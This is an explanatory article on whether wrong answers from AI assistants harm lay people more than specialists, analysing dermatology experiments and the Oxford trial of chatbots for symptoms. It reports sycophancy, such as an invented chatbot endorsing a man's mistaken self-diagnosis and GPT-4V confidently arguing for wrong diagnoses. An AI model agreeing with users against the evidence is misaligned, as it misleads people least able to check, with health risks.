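# How the errors of AI assistants harm experts and non-experts differently

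## What makes one user more exposed to a wrong answer than another

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. They use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Most of the answers are good, but some are wrong, and the wrong ones usually read just as well as the others. Researchers in medicine, education and programming have been studying who is harmed by these errors, and in particular whether a wrong answer does more harm to patients, students and other people without training in a subject than to specialists who get the same answer.

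Many people are in that position. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health, 25% to work out what is causing their symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. AI use is even more common for schoolwork, with 70% of US teenagers reporting it in Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026).

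In an invented example, a 58-year-old man notices that his jaw aches when he climbs stairs. He asks a chatbot what to do and adds that he thinks he grinds his teeth at night. The chatbot agrees that grinding is the likely cause, explains how jaw muscles tire, and recommends a mouth guard, which he buys. A doctor who types the same words gets the same reply, but knows that jaw pain that comes with effort and goes away with rest can be angina, a sign that the heart is short of blood, and wants an ECG that day.

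Unlike the man, the doctor has domain expertise, which means knowledge and practice in the field the question belongs to. Domain expertise is narrower than education and different from skill with chatbots. The same doctor is a non-specialist when asking about a leaking roof.

The chatbot's reply is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The man shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes when discussing hiring software, Mosier and colleagues describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguish errors of commission, where someone follows a bad instruction (the mouth guard), from errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the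 machine raised no alarm (the man never calls the doctor).

Deference means following the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong. People who know nothing about a subject can reasonably defer to a system that is nearly always right, but they are exposed when it errs. They can protect themselves through verification, which means checking an answer against knowledge or evidence that does not come from the assistant. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not count. Whether people verify depends partly on their confidence calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who feels 90% sure is right about nine times in ten. The man with the sore jaw now feels quite sure, so he does not look for other evidence.

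### From error to harm

A wrong answer does damage only if four things happen in a row. The model errs, the user fails to notice, the user acts on the answer, and nobody further along puts it right. The chance of harm is the product of the four chances, each taken on the condition that the earlier things have happened:

P(harm) = P(error) × P(unnoticed) × P(acted on) × P(uncorrected)

Because the terms multiply, modest differences between users compound. A user who is twice as likely as another to go wrong at each of the four points is sixteen times as likely to come to harm. Multiplication also means that one very good safeguard at any point greatly reduces the overall risk.

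Expertise can also change how likely the model is to err, because experts ask different questions. A doctor writing the question would have included the man's age, his blood pressure and the link with effort, and left out the teeth. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of beginners using LLMs on machine-learning problems, notes that the model may well be able to give the right advice, but novices often fail to get it because they cannot frame a good question or pick out the relevant part of the reply. A novice who includes a guess in the question also risks having a sycophantic model agree with it.

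There is some evidence on the other side. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested how models respond when a prompt says that someone has endorsed a particular answer. The models moved further toward that answer when the endorser's stated expertise was greater, even if the answer was wrong. One small model became more confident in a wrong answer to a medical exam question when the prompt said a board-certified physician had endorsed it. No real doctors took part, only labels in a prompt, and the models resisted more on medical questions than on mathematical ones. Still, a physician who opens with her title and a mistaken hunch might get a worse answer than a patient who just lists his symptoms.

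Patients may also read different answers from the ones researchers test. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to the same OpenAI models through ChatGPT and through the API, the programmers' connection that most evaluations use. The clinical content differed only a little, but the presentation differed much more. With GPT-5.3, replies averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API, and the ChatGPT replies were easier to read. With GPT-5.4, the API replies were easier to read. An accuracy figure from the API is therefore probably a fair first estimate of the accuracy patients get, but a study of how persuasive the answers are should use the consumer product.

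How persuasive an answer is affects whether the user notices that it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) says LLMs differ from older automated aids in two ways. They explain their advice fluently, which makes it more credible, and they sound the same on every subject, so a reader who can't check the subject has little basis for judging the answer. Orson Xu, a researcher at Columbia University, says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, whereas for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". The chatbot's account of tired jaw muscles is sound physiology, and it persuades the man because he has nothing to compare it with.

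A wrong answer is even harder to notice when it agrees with what the user already thinks. According to *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, a recommendation that matches the user's first guess may entrench that guess, whether or not it is correct. The same could plausibly happen to doctors, who also make first guesses.

Experts are less likely than non-experts to believe a wrong answer, but an expert who does believe one can harm more people. A patient cannot prescribe himself heart medication, and the main harmful thing he can do is stay at home instead of seeing a doctor. FOX 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions* relays Gallup's estimate, from a survey with West Health, that 14 million Americans have skipped a doctor's visit because of AI information. The estimate is not a count of injuries, since some of those visits would have been pointless, and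 West Health (2026) stresses that more than half of users turn to AI before or after seeing a doctor. A doctor can prescribe, operate and send people home, so she can repeat a mistake across a whole list of patients.

Users are also more exposed when nobody else is there to catch the mistake. In a hospital, colleagues, pharmacists and laboratory results can reveal it. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organization, found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. Many of the rest presumably had nothing wrong with them. But among users with household incomes under $40,000, about a third gave the cost of a provider as a major reason for asking an AI, so a lack of money exposes them as much as a lack of knowledge. A later KFF poll found that most AI users were confident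 they could tell true health information from false, which gives them another reason not to ask anyone else. Even a visit to the doctor may not correct the error quickly because, as Columbia DBMI observes, the doctor must find the right diagnosis and also talk the patient out of the wrong one.

### The net effect

Counting only the harm would be unfair to the assistants, which are right much more often than they are wrong. A short formula puts the two sides together. Suppose the assistant is right on a fraction *a* of questions. When it is right it raises the user's accuracy by *G* percentage points, and when it is wrong it lowers the user's accuracy by *L* points. The average change is then

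*aG* − (1 − *a*)*L*

and this comes to zero when *a* = *L*/(*G* + *L*), the break-even accuracy. Above that figure people do better on average with the assistant than without it. If *G* is 20 and *L* is 30, the break-even accuracy is 30/50, or 60%. Real values can be of this order: when lay people judged photographs of moles with the help of LLM explanations, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured a *G* of 13.4 and an *L* of 21.1, which puts break-even near 61%.

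The average effect can be positive even when some users are seriously harmed. Suppose *G* is still 20 and *L* is still 30, the assistant is right 95% of the time, and 1,000 people ask it one question each. Of the 950 who get a right answer, 190 decide correctly who would otherwise have gone wrong. Of the 50 who get a wrong answer, 15 go wrong who would otherwise have been right. The average gain is 17.5 points, but the formula gives every decision the same weight. If the 190 have learned the name of a rash and the 15 include the man with angina, the average is a poor guide to whether the assistant did more good than harm.

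For that reason, the more useful studies report gains and losses separately. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports both for 5,264 AI-assisted readings of lung tissue. The reader went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 readings (9.1%). Accuracy fell in 32 (0.6%), and in 12 of those the reader dropped a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one. In another 81 readings, the final diagnosis matched the model's error, but the reader had also been wrong without the AI. Those 81 add nothing to *L*, which measures only what people lose compared with how they would have done alone.

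*G* and *L* also change as models improve. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes "automation complacency", in which people are least likely to catch errors from a system that has generally been reliable, especially when they are busy and near the end of a shift. So *L* may grow as *a* rises. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and *L* rises from 30 to 50 because users have relaxed. The average loss across all questions still falls, from 3 points to 2.5, but each person who encounters an error loses more than before.

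### Most to gain, least means of checking

One would expect non-specialists to benefit most from AI assistants, because they start with the least knowledge and often have nobody else to ask. But one would also expect errors to harm them most, because they are least able to tell when an answer is wrong.

Both can be true of the same person. Let *h* be a user's accuracy without help, and assume for simplicity that it is the same on the questions the assistant gets right and on those it gets wrong. A right answer helps only somebody who would have been wrong, and only if that person takes the advice, so *G* is (1 − *h*) times the chance of following good advice. A wrong answer hurts only somebody who would have been right, so *L* is *h* times the chance of following bad advice. Here are two made-up users of an assistant that is right 90% of the time:

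| | Non-specialist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 50% | 80% |
| Follows good advice | 80% | 50% |
| Follows bad advice | 80% | 10% |
| *G* | 40 points | 10 points |
| *L* | 40 points | 8 points |
| Average change | +32 points | +8.2 points |
| Accuracy when the assistant errs | 10% | 72% |

Non-specialists gain about four times as much as specialists on average, but lose five times as much when the assistant errs. A study has to report both results to show that the assistant narrows the gap between the two groups on average but widens it when it errs.

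The specialist in the table also fails to use half of the good advice, which is realistic. Summarizing earlier work, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that experts tend to discount even superior recommendations, and that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice when it contradicts their first diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial with the now dated GPT-4 in which physicians with access to the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. So the firmness that protects an expert from bad advice can also make her lose much of the benefit of good advice.

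The table does not measure how a wrong answer affects a person's chance of being corrected. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has almost no accuracy to lose, so *L* must be small. But before asking the assistant, he may have known he was ignorant and might have asked a doctor. If the assistant leaves him just as wrong but much more certain, he is less likely to be corrected.

### Wrong now, or less able later

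Everything so far concerns immediate error, where somebody acts on a wrong answer. Lost learning is a different harm, and even an assistant that gives correct answers can cause it. If a student copies ten correct answers from an assistant, the damage appears only when they have to solve the eleventh problem alone. Researchers call how well someone does without the assistant "unassisted performance", and it can't be measured while the student is still using the AI.

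Sánchez also treats automation bias and the loss of unassisted skill as separate risks for doctors, each with its own evidence. Among students the two are easy to confuse, partly because the same tool can teach or replace the teaching. In the Common Sense Media survey, 66% of the teenagers who use AI say it helps them understand their schoolwork, 63% get answers from it, and 39% feel they are missing out on learning when they use it to complete assignments. At least 29% of these teenagers both get answers from AI and say it helps them understand, since 66% and 63% add up to 129%. These figures are self-reported, and students may be poor judges of what they have learned.

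The distinction affects what better models can fix. A more accurate assistant makes fewer immediate errors, but accuracy alone doesn't help the student who copies its answers, and may well give him more reason to copy. The two harms also reinforce each other. A student who skips algebra this year doesn't learn what he would need next year to notice that the assistant had dropped a minus sign.

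## Skin-lesion diagnosis by lay people, medical students and doctors

Immediate errors are easier to measure than lost learning. Skin-lesion diagnosis is convenient for measuring them because a laboratory can confirm the right answer, and people with no training can still judge a photograph of a mole. The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues tested lay people, medical students and doctors. The team ran its experiments in 2024, released a preprint in December 2025 and published the work in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The preprint's main figures match those that Columbia DBMI and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) give for the published version.

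### How the experiments worked

The 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Before starting, they read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border. The pool of photographs was half melanomas and half moles, with light and dark skin in equal numbers. The researchers picked each participant's photographs so that the AI was right about exactly ten of the 12, an accuracy of 83.3%, which is close to what the model achieved in testing.

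The 153 primary care physicians, who had six years of practice on average, and the 320 medical students had a harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed in up to three possible diagnoses without a list to choose from, although the text box completed disease names as they typed. Most of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer. They received advice from a different model, with an expected accuracy of about 79%.

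Each participant got the AI's help in one of four forms:

- the bare prediction, meaning a diagnosis and the model's confidence in it
- a heat map over the photograph, showing which areas had contributed most to the prediction
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- an LLM explanation, a few bullet points in plain language giving reasons for the diagnosis

A separate image classifier, not the LLM, made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis to GPT-4V, a now dated OpenAI model that could read images, and told it to explain the diagnosis. Their prompt told it to list only the criteria it was certain of and write nothing else. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V therefore wrote a short case for the wrong diagnosis without expressing any doubt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have made the tone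 more confident. A chatbot that looks at the mole and makes its own diagnosis might hedge more. But a patient who tells a sycophantic chatbot what he thinks he has, as the man with the sore jaw did, is making much the same request as the researchers did.

The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's output. In the human-first condition, participants answered alone, then saw the output and could change their answer. In the AI-first condition, they saw the photograph and the output together and answered. The output then disappeared, and they could reconsider. Combining the four forms of help with the two orders gave eight groups, each with about 78 lay people and 19 physicians. The before-and-after results come from the human-first groups, because only they gave an answer without help.

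### What lay people gained and lost

The lay people were right 69.7% of the time without help and 75.8% with the AI. All four forms of help raised average accuracy, but with each one, accuracy fell more on the photographs the AI got wrong than it rose on those it got right. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the net-effect formula, *aG* − (1 − *a*)*L*, to the measured gains and losses.

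| Form of help | Gain when AI right (*G*) | Loss when AI wrong (*L*) | Average change at 83.3% accuracy | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | 8.6 points | 14.6 points | +4.7 points | 62.9% |
| Heat map | 9.5 points | 15.3 points | +5.4 points | 61.7% |
| Similar images | 10.9 points | 17.0 points | +6.3 points | 60.9% |
| LLM explanation | 13.4 points | 21.1 points | +7.7 points | 61.2% |

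For the LLM explanation, the sum is (10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) = 11.17 − 3.52 = 7.65 points. For the bare prediction, it is 7.17 − 2.43, or about 4.7 points. Both are within a tenth of a point of the averages the researchers measured directly.

The LLM explanation produces the highest average accuracy, but it also does the most harm when the AI is wrong. If 100 people judge 12 photographs each, replacing the bare prediction with an LLM explanation adds 48 correct answers in the 1,000 cases where the AI is right and removes 13 in the 200 cases where it is wrong. A designer who looks at the total sees a net gain of 35 correct answers, even though a wrong prediction now does about 45% more harm to the person who receives it.

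The LLM explanation and the bare prediction give the same average when 4.8*a* = 6.5(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy. This happens at 57.5%, where both leave people worse off than no AI at all. So on these figures, whenever the AI is worth using, a designer who looks only at average accuracy will choose the LLM explanation, even though its errors do more harm.

These calculations assume that *G* and *L* stay the same when the AI's accuracy changes, but they probably don't. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested doctors with one of two AI systems. One was right 47% of the time, and the other, which the researchers had artificially improved, was right 84% of the time. The researchers didn't tell the doctors how accurate either system was, but the doctors saw the correct diagnosis after each case.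 On images where both systems made the same suggestion, primary care physicians changed their diagnoses in 54% of cases with the weaker system and 61% with the stronger one. Dermatologists changed theirs in 40% and 47% of cases.

So people follow a worse AI less, which should shrink both *G* and *L*. If both shrank in the same proportion, the break-even accuracy would not change, because it depends only on their ratio. If people also became more selective about which advice they followed, the break-even accuracy would fall.

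The 83.3% also applies only to the experiment, not to skin AI in general. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The AI's diagnosis matched the final laboratory diagnosis in only 28.6% of them. This figure can't be used directly in the formula, because that system had more diagnoses to choose from and was designed to name a cancer even when a harmless mole was much more likely. But a patient has no easy way to find out whether an app is above or below break-even.

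### More following, without better judgment

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the study, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps it. Most of that difference comes from the lay people's starting accuracy of about 70%, which left about 30 points to gain from good advice and 70 to lose from bad advice. If we assume that they started out equally accurate on the photographs the model got right and those it got wrong, the gain of 13.4 points and loss of 21.1 points with LLM explanations mean that they followed good advice about 44% of the time when they had been wrong, and bad advice about 30% of the time when they had been right. When they saw the prediction without an explanation, the rates were about 28% and 21%.

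So lay people had some ability to tell good advice from bad. If they had none, they would have followed both equally often, and the break-even accuracy would have equaled their own accuracy of 69.7%. The LLM explanations raised the rates of following good and bad advice by roughly half each, so they did little to help people decide when to follow the AI.

The statistics support that conclusion better than they support the individual figures. Compared with the bare prediction, the LLM explanation's larger gain (p = 0.18), larger loss (p = 0.11) and better average (p = 0.10) could each be due to chance. The swing between photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong was about 11 points wider with LLM explanations, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). It is fairly safe to say that the explanations tied people's answers more closely to the AI's, but less certain that they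 improved average accuracy more than a bare prediction would.

The quality of the explanation did not seem to matter much to lay readers. Three dermatologists rated the heat maps, similar images and LLM texts for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay readers gained about 11 points more from a poor LLM text than from a poor heat map, and about 9 more than from poorly chosen similar images. They benefited because the diagnosis was correct, but the result suggests that the text persuaded them for reasons other than its content.

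GPT-4V's explanations were rarely outright fabrications. More often, GPT-4V cited a real criterion that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. In one case the classifier called an odd-looking but benign mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognized warning sign, but most moles have some, so a reader who checks the photograph will probably see it. A dermatologist would know how much asymmetry is suspicious. When the AI was wrong, LLM explanations also made people's confidence match their accuracy less well.

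The 6-point average improvement is less valuable to health than it looks because nearly all of it came from moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI reduced false alarms, which cause worry and perhaps unnecessary appointments. But people photograph a mole mainly to find out whether it is cancer, and the AI did not make lay people better at spotting cancer.

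### Physicians and medical students

At first, the physicians' leading diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the right answer was among their three diagnoses only 16.1% of the time. With the AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. On the images the AI got wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever form of help they had.

Physicians gained least from the LLM explanation, which had helped lay people most. It raised their top-1 accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though this difference may be due to chance. LLM explanations more clearly improved physicians' calibration, raising the correlation between their confidence and whether they were right from 0.08 without AI to 0.49. Their calibration improved even on images that the AI got wrong, where LLM explanations had made lay people's calibration worse.

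Since the lay people and the physicians did different tasks, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to medical students. They counted how many people in each group were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only on images that the AI got right. After adjustment for age, experience and other characteristics, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease.

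In the preprint's tables, participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were deferential less often than those with one to three years, by about 16 points, but those with five to ten years and those with more than 20 did not clearly differ from the one-to-three-year group. This pattern is less consistent than Columbia DBMI's statement that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". People who did better on three short logic puzzles were also less often deferential, whatever their medical experience, so general carefulness seems to offer some protection alongside dermatological knowledge.

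### Two uses of one explanation

Xu and colleagues attribute the contrast to doctors having the knowledge to check the AI's reasons, which lay people lack. They add that an LLM's text takes less effort to accept than the other forms of help, because people have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs, whereas the text gives them a complete argument. The text can also change what people see, because someone who has just read "irregular border" looks at the mole again and finds one.

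The calibration results fit this account well. A physician who checks the AI's reasons against her own knowledge should be better able to judge whether she is right, even when the AI is wrong. The physicians' confidence ratings suggest that this is the case.

The lay people who lost 21.1 points were in the human-first condition, so they had already looked at the mole, chosen an answer and recorded their confidence before they saw anything from the AI. Their having an opinion first did not protect them. This counts against the simplest version of the account Zewe quotes from Xu, in which a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. If the account is right, the physician's protection must lie in the knowledge behind the opinion, or in the confidence that comes with it.

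### How little the physicians had to lose

Concluding that the physicians resisted bad advice has a more basic problem. A wrong suggestion lowers a score only when it replaces a right answer, and the physicians had few right answers. Even if they had copied every wrong diagnosis the AI offered, they could have lost only about 11.5 points, while the lay people could have lost about 70. Statisticians call this a floor effect because a score near the bottom can't fall far.

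If the physicians had followed bad advice 30% of the time, as often as lay people with LLM explanations did, their accuracy would have dropped by 30% of 11.5, or about 3.5 points. In the human-first condition, around 19 physicians used each form of help, and each physician saw two or three images that the AI got wrong. That makes about 50 answers per form of help, so the drop would have been one or two answers, too few for the experiment to detect. Physicians could therefore have followed bad advice as often as lay people did and still produced the same flat result.

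The physicians showed no sign of being unusually stubborn or trusting when the AI gave good advice. If wrong advice did not lower their accuracy, their average gain of 21.5 points implies a gain of about 27 points on the images the AI got right. The most they could have gained on those images was 88.5 points, so they made the AI's correct answer their leading diagnosis about 30% of the time when they would otherwise have been wrong. They added it to their list of three diagnoses much more often, about two-thirds of the time. Listing a suggestion without committing to it is sensible for a doctor, who can order a test to decide between the possibilities. The lay people had only two answers to choose from, so they could not do this.

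Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, and there are more opportunities for this when doctors are often wrong to begin with. To detect these switches, researchers have to record whether the final diagnosis matches the AI's wrong one.

Groh and colleagues gave 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians the same task, with images from the same set. Participants typed up to three diagnoses and then decided whether to accept an AI suggestion. The experiment closely resembles the one Xu's team later gave to doctors. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell by 1.2 percentage points in both groups, and neither drop was distinguishable from zero. Each group replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases.

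But when all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the AI's wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis in 10% of cases and primary care physicians in 14%. Primary care physicians were also wrong on all three more often, as they listed the right diagnosis only about half as often as dermatologists. Both rates of following the AI are much lower than the lay rate of about 30%, which gives some support to the idea that doctors resist bad advice. The comparison is loose, though, because a doctor who rejects a suggestion can choose among hundreds of other diseases, while a lay person who doubts that a mole is harmless has only one other answer to give. In other experiments, doctors have followed errors that researchers planted in the advice.

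### What the "deferential" label measures

The comparison between physicians and students avoids the problem of different tasks, but it relies on the "deferential" label. Participants were labeled deferential if they got wrong every image that the AI got wrong. Each person saw only two or three such images, so they could get them all wrong without listening to the AI at all.

If her answers are independent, a physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885²) of missing two images in a row and a 69% chance of missing three. So roughly three in four physicians who ignored the AI would still count as deferential, provided they got something right elsewhere. A lay person who ignores the AI and is right 69.7% of the time has only a 9% chance (0.303²) of missing two in a row. The "deferential" label therefore measures both deference and ability, and for the doctors'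 task it measures mostly ability.

This weakens the comparison with students. If the students knew less dermatology than the physicians, more of them would have misdiagnosed every image the AI got wrong even without its help, which could account for some or all of the 6.7-point difference. The lower share among people who knew more about skin disease could have the same explanation.

Xu and colleagues report that deferential lay people had been right 65.8% of the time before seeing the AI's answer, against 72.5% for the rest, and that deferential physicians also started out less accurate than their colleagues. They conclude that the users who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This may well be true, but the finding partly follows from how deference was defined, because people who are worse at the task are more likely to be labelled deferential whether or not they defer. A better measure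 would count how often each person switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, over many more than two or three images.

### Answering before or after the AI

The researchers randomly assigned people to the human-first and AI-first groups, so both groups should have been equally able, and comparing them avoids the ability problem. Among lay people, the deferential share was about 8 points higher when the AI's output came first. Among physicians with LLM explanations, it was 19 points higher, the largest rise in any physician group. The likely cause is anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgments toward it. The effect seems to have lasted, since the AI-first participants gave their final answers after the AI's output had disappeared.

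If this is right, it qualifies the physicians' apparent resistance, which the researchers measured only among those who had answered first. Xu told Columbia DBMI that showing LLM explanations first produced particularly strong deference even among physicians. But the evidence is thin, because each group had only about 19 physicians and a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. After adjustment for the physicians' characteristics, the difference shrank to 12 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.15). With the bare prediction, there was no difference. The increase among lay people was not statistically significant either.

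The order also did not change people's final accuracy. The difference between the two orders was half a percentage point for lay people and two points for physicians, both well within chance. Deferring to an AI that is right about 80% of the time gives the correct answer on most images, so average accuracy could hide any extra mistakes on the rest.

Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This is probably good advice, since it takes only a few seconds and leaves a record of what the doctor thought on her own. There is less reason to expect it to help the public, because the lay people who lost 21.1 points to bad advice explained by an LLM had followed the same procedure.

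### Clinicians of different skill on the same images

In other dermatology experiments that gave clinicians of different skill the same task, the less skilled gained more from AI. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians sorted skin lesions into seven types with and without an AI called PanDerm. With the AI, accuracy rose by 17% among the least competent, 12% in the middle group and 6% among the most competent. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024) pooled ten studies in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* and found the same pattern. AI raised the share of cancers that dermatologists caught from 81.8% to 86.5%. Among clinicians without dermatology training, such as family doctors, nurse practitioners and medical students, the share rose from 66.3% to 79.3%.

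When AI helps non-specialists catch more cancers, it may also lead them to raise more false alarms. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports a set of results in which AI raised the share of cancers that generalists caught from 64.6% to 92.5%, but lowered the share of harmless lesions that they correctly cleared by 6.3 percentage points. With AI, expert dermatologists caught 2.1 percentage points more of the cancers and cleared at least as many harmless lesions. Krakowski and colleagues, however, found that non-specialists improved on harmless lesions as well. The difference probably depends on how readily each AI classifies a lesion as cancer. If an AI does so readily, generalists who follow it will also flag more harmless lesions, whereas experts will overrule some of its false alarms.

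There is much less evidence about losses. Two of the twelve studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed reported that clinicians did worse when the AI's recommendation was wrong. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study, cites experimental findings that experienced clinicians largely ignored the AI when they were confident, and that inexperienced ones were more likely to accept output that contradicted their first decision. This put the inexperienced clinicians at risk when the tool was poor. These findings, which come from clinicians doing one kind of task, match what Xu's team believes about physicians and the public.

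Groh and colleagues found that dermatologists and primary care physicians were both less accurate on images of dark skin than of light skin before they saw the AI's suggestions. The weaker of the two AI systems was about equally accurate on both, but its suggestions widened the primary care physicians' gap by five points, with no clear sign of the same among dermatologists. The researchers suggest that the AI prompts doctors to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. An AI that is equally accurate for all patients can therefore still leave some with less accurate diagnoses, if the doctor using it knows less about how disease looks on their skin. In Xu's experiment, where the AI was right about 79% of the time, the physicians' gap instead narrowed slightly, from 4.6 points to 2.9.

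## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

In the skin-lesion experiments, the AI received the photograph directly and returned a single diagnosis. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to describe it, then usually has to choose among several possible causes. Either step can go wrong even if the model's medical knowledge is sound. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much accuracy people lost at each step in their trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

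### The Oxford trial

The researchers, most of them at Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten vignettes describing a patient and treated the symptoms as their own. The conditions ranged from a cold and hay fever to gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants then chose the care they needed on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

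Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each vignette. Four others, who did not know those answers, had listed the conditions worth considering. The scoring was generous, because a participant needed to name only one condition from the combined list. Meningitis, for example, counted as relevant for the brain hemorrhage.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full vignettes directly to the models.

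| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants' own answers were much worse. Those using an LLM named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. The control group did so in 47% of cases, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. The control group's odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times those of the LLM users, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.45 to 2.13. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had flagged.

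The groups did not differ detectably in their choice of care. About 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Going to the right place matters more to a sick person than naming the disease, so the trial is better evidence that LLMs failed to help than that they did damage. The control group also had help, so the trial compared using an LLM with using Google. That comparison would be harder to run today because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Those summaries were still in limited use in 2024.

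Participants who used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. They apparently had no way of noticing this, and they were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to family and friends for medical questions.

### What users leave out

When given the whole vignette, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In real conversations, where a lay person described the case, they did so only about 69% of the time. The chance that the model errs therefore rose about sixfold, from about 5% to about 31%.

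Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those 16 the user never added more symptoms. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a participant given the gallstones vignette who wrote about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour. The participant left out where the pain was and how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

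The models also made mistakes. One focused its reply on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. Another recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Several users mostly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which restrict the possible answers. The man with the sore jaw similarly restricted them when he mentioned grinding his teeth.

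Two participants given the brain hemorrhage vignette got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o told the first that it might be a migraine or a tension headache, and suggested a dark room and over-the-counter painkillers. It told the second to go to the emergency room, since the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain hemorrhage. The second participant had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, while the first had not mentioned that it was sudden.

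"Very, very small words make very big differences," Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the newspaper. Someone without medical training may overlook the word "suddenly," but a doctor knows that a severe headache with a sudden onset may be a bleed, and asks about the onset if the patient doesn't mention it. The vignette included the sudden onset, but the first participant evidently didn't realize that it mattered. GPT-4o was also at fault, because a stiff neck and pain from light are enough to raise the possibility of meningitis, yet GPT-4o didn't mention meningitis or ask how the headache had started.

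### What users fail to pick out

The larger loss came after the conversation. A relevant condition appeared in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so participants whose conversation included a relevant condition wrote one down at most about half the time.

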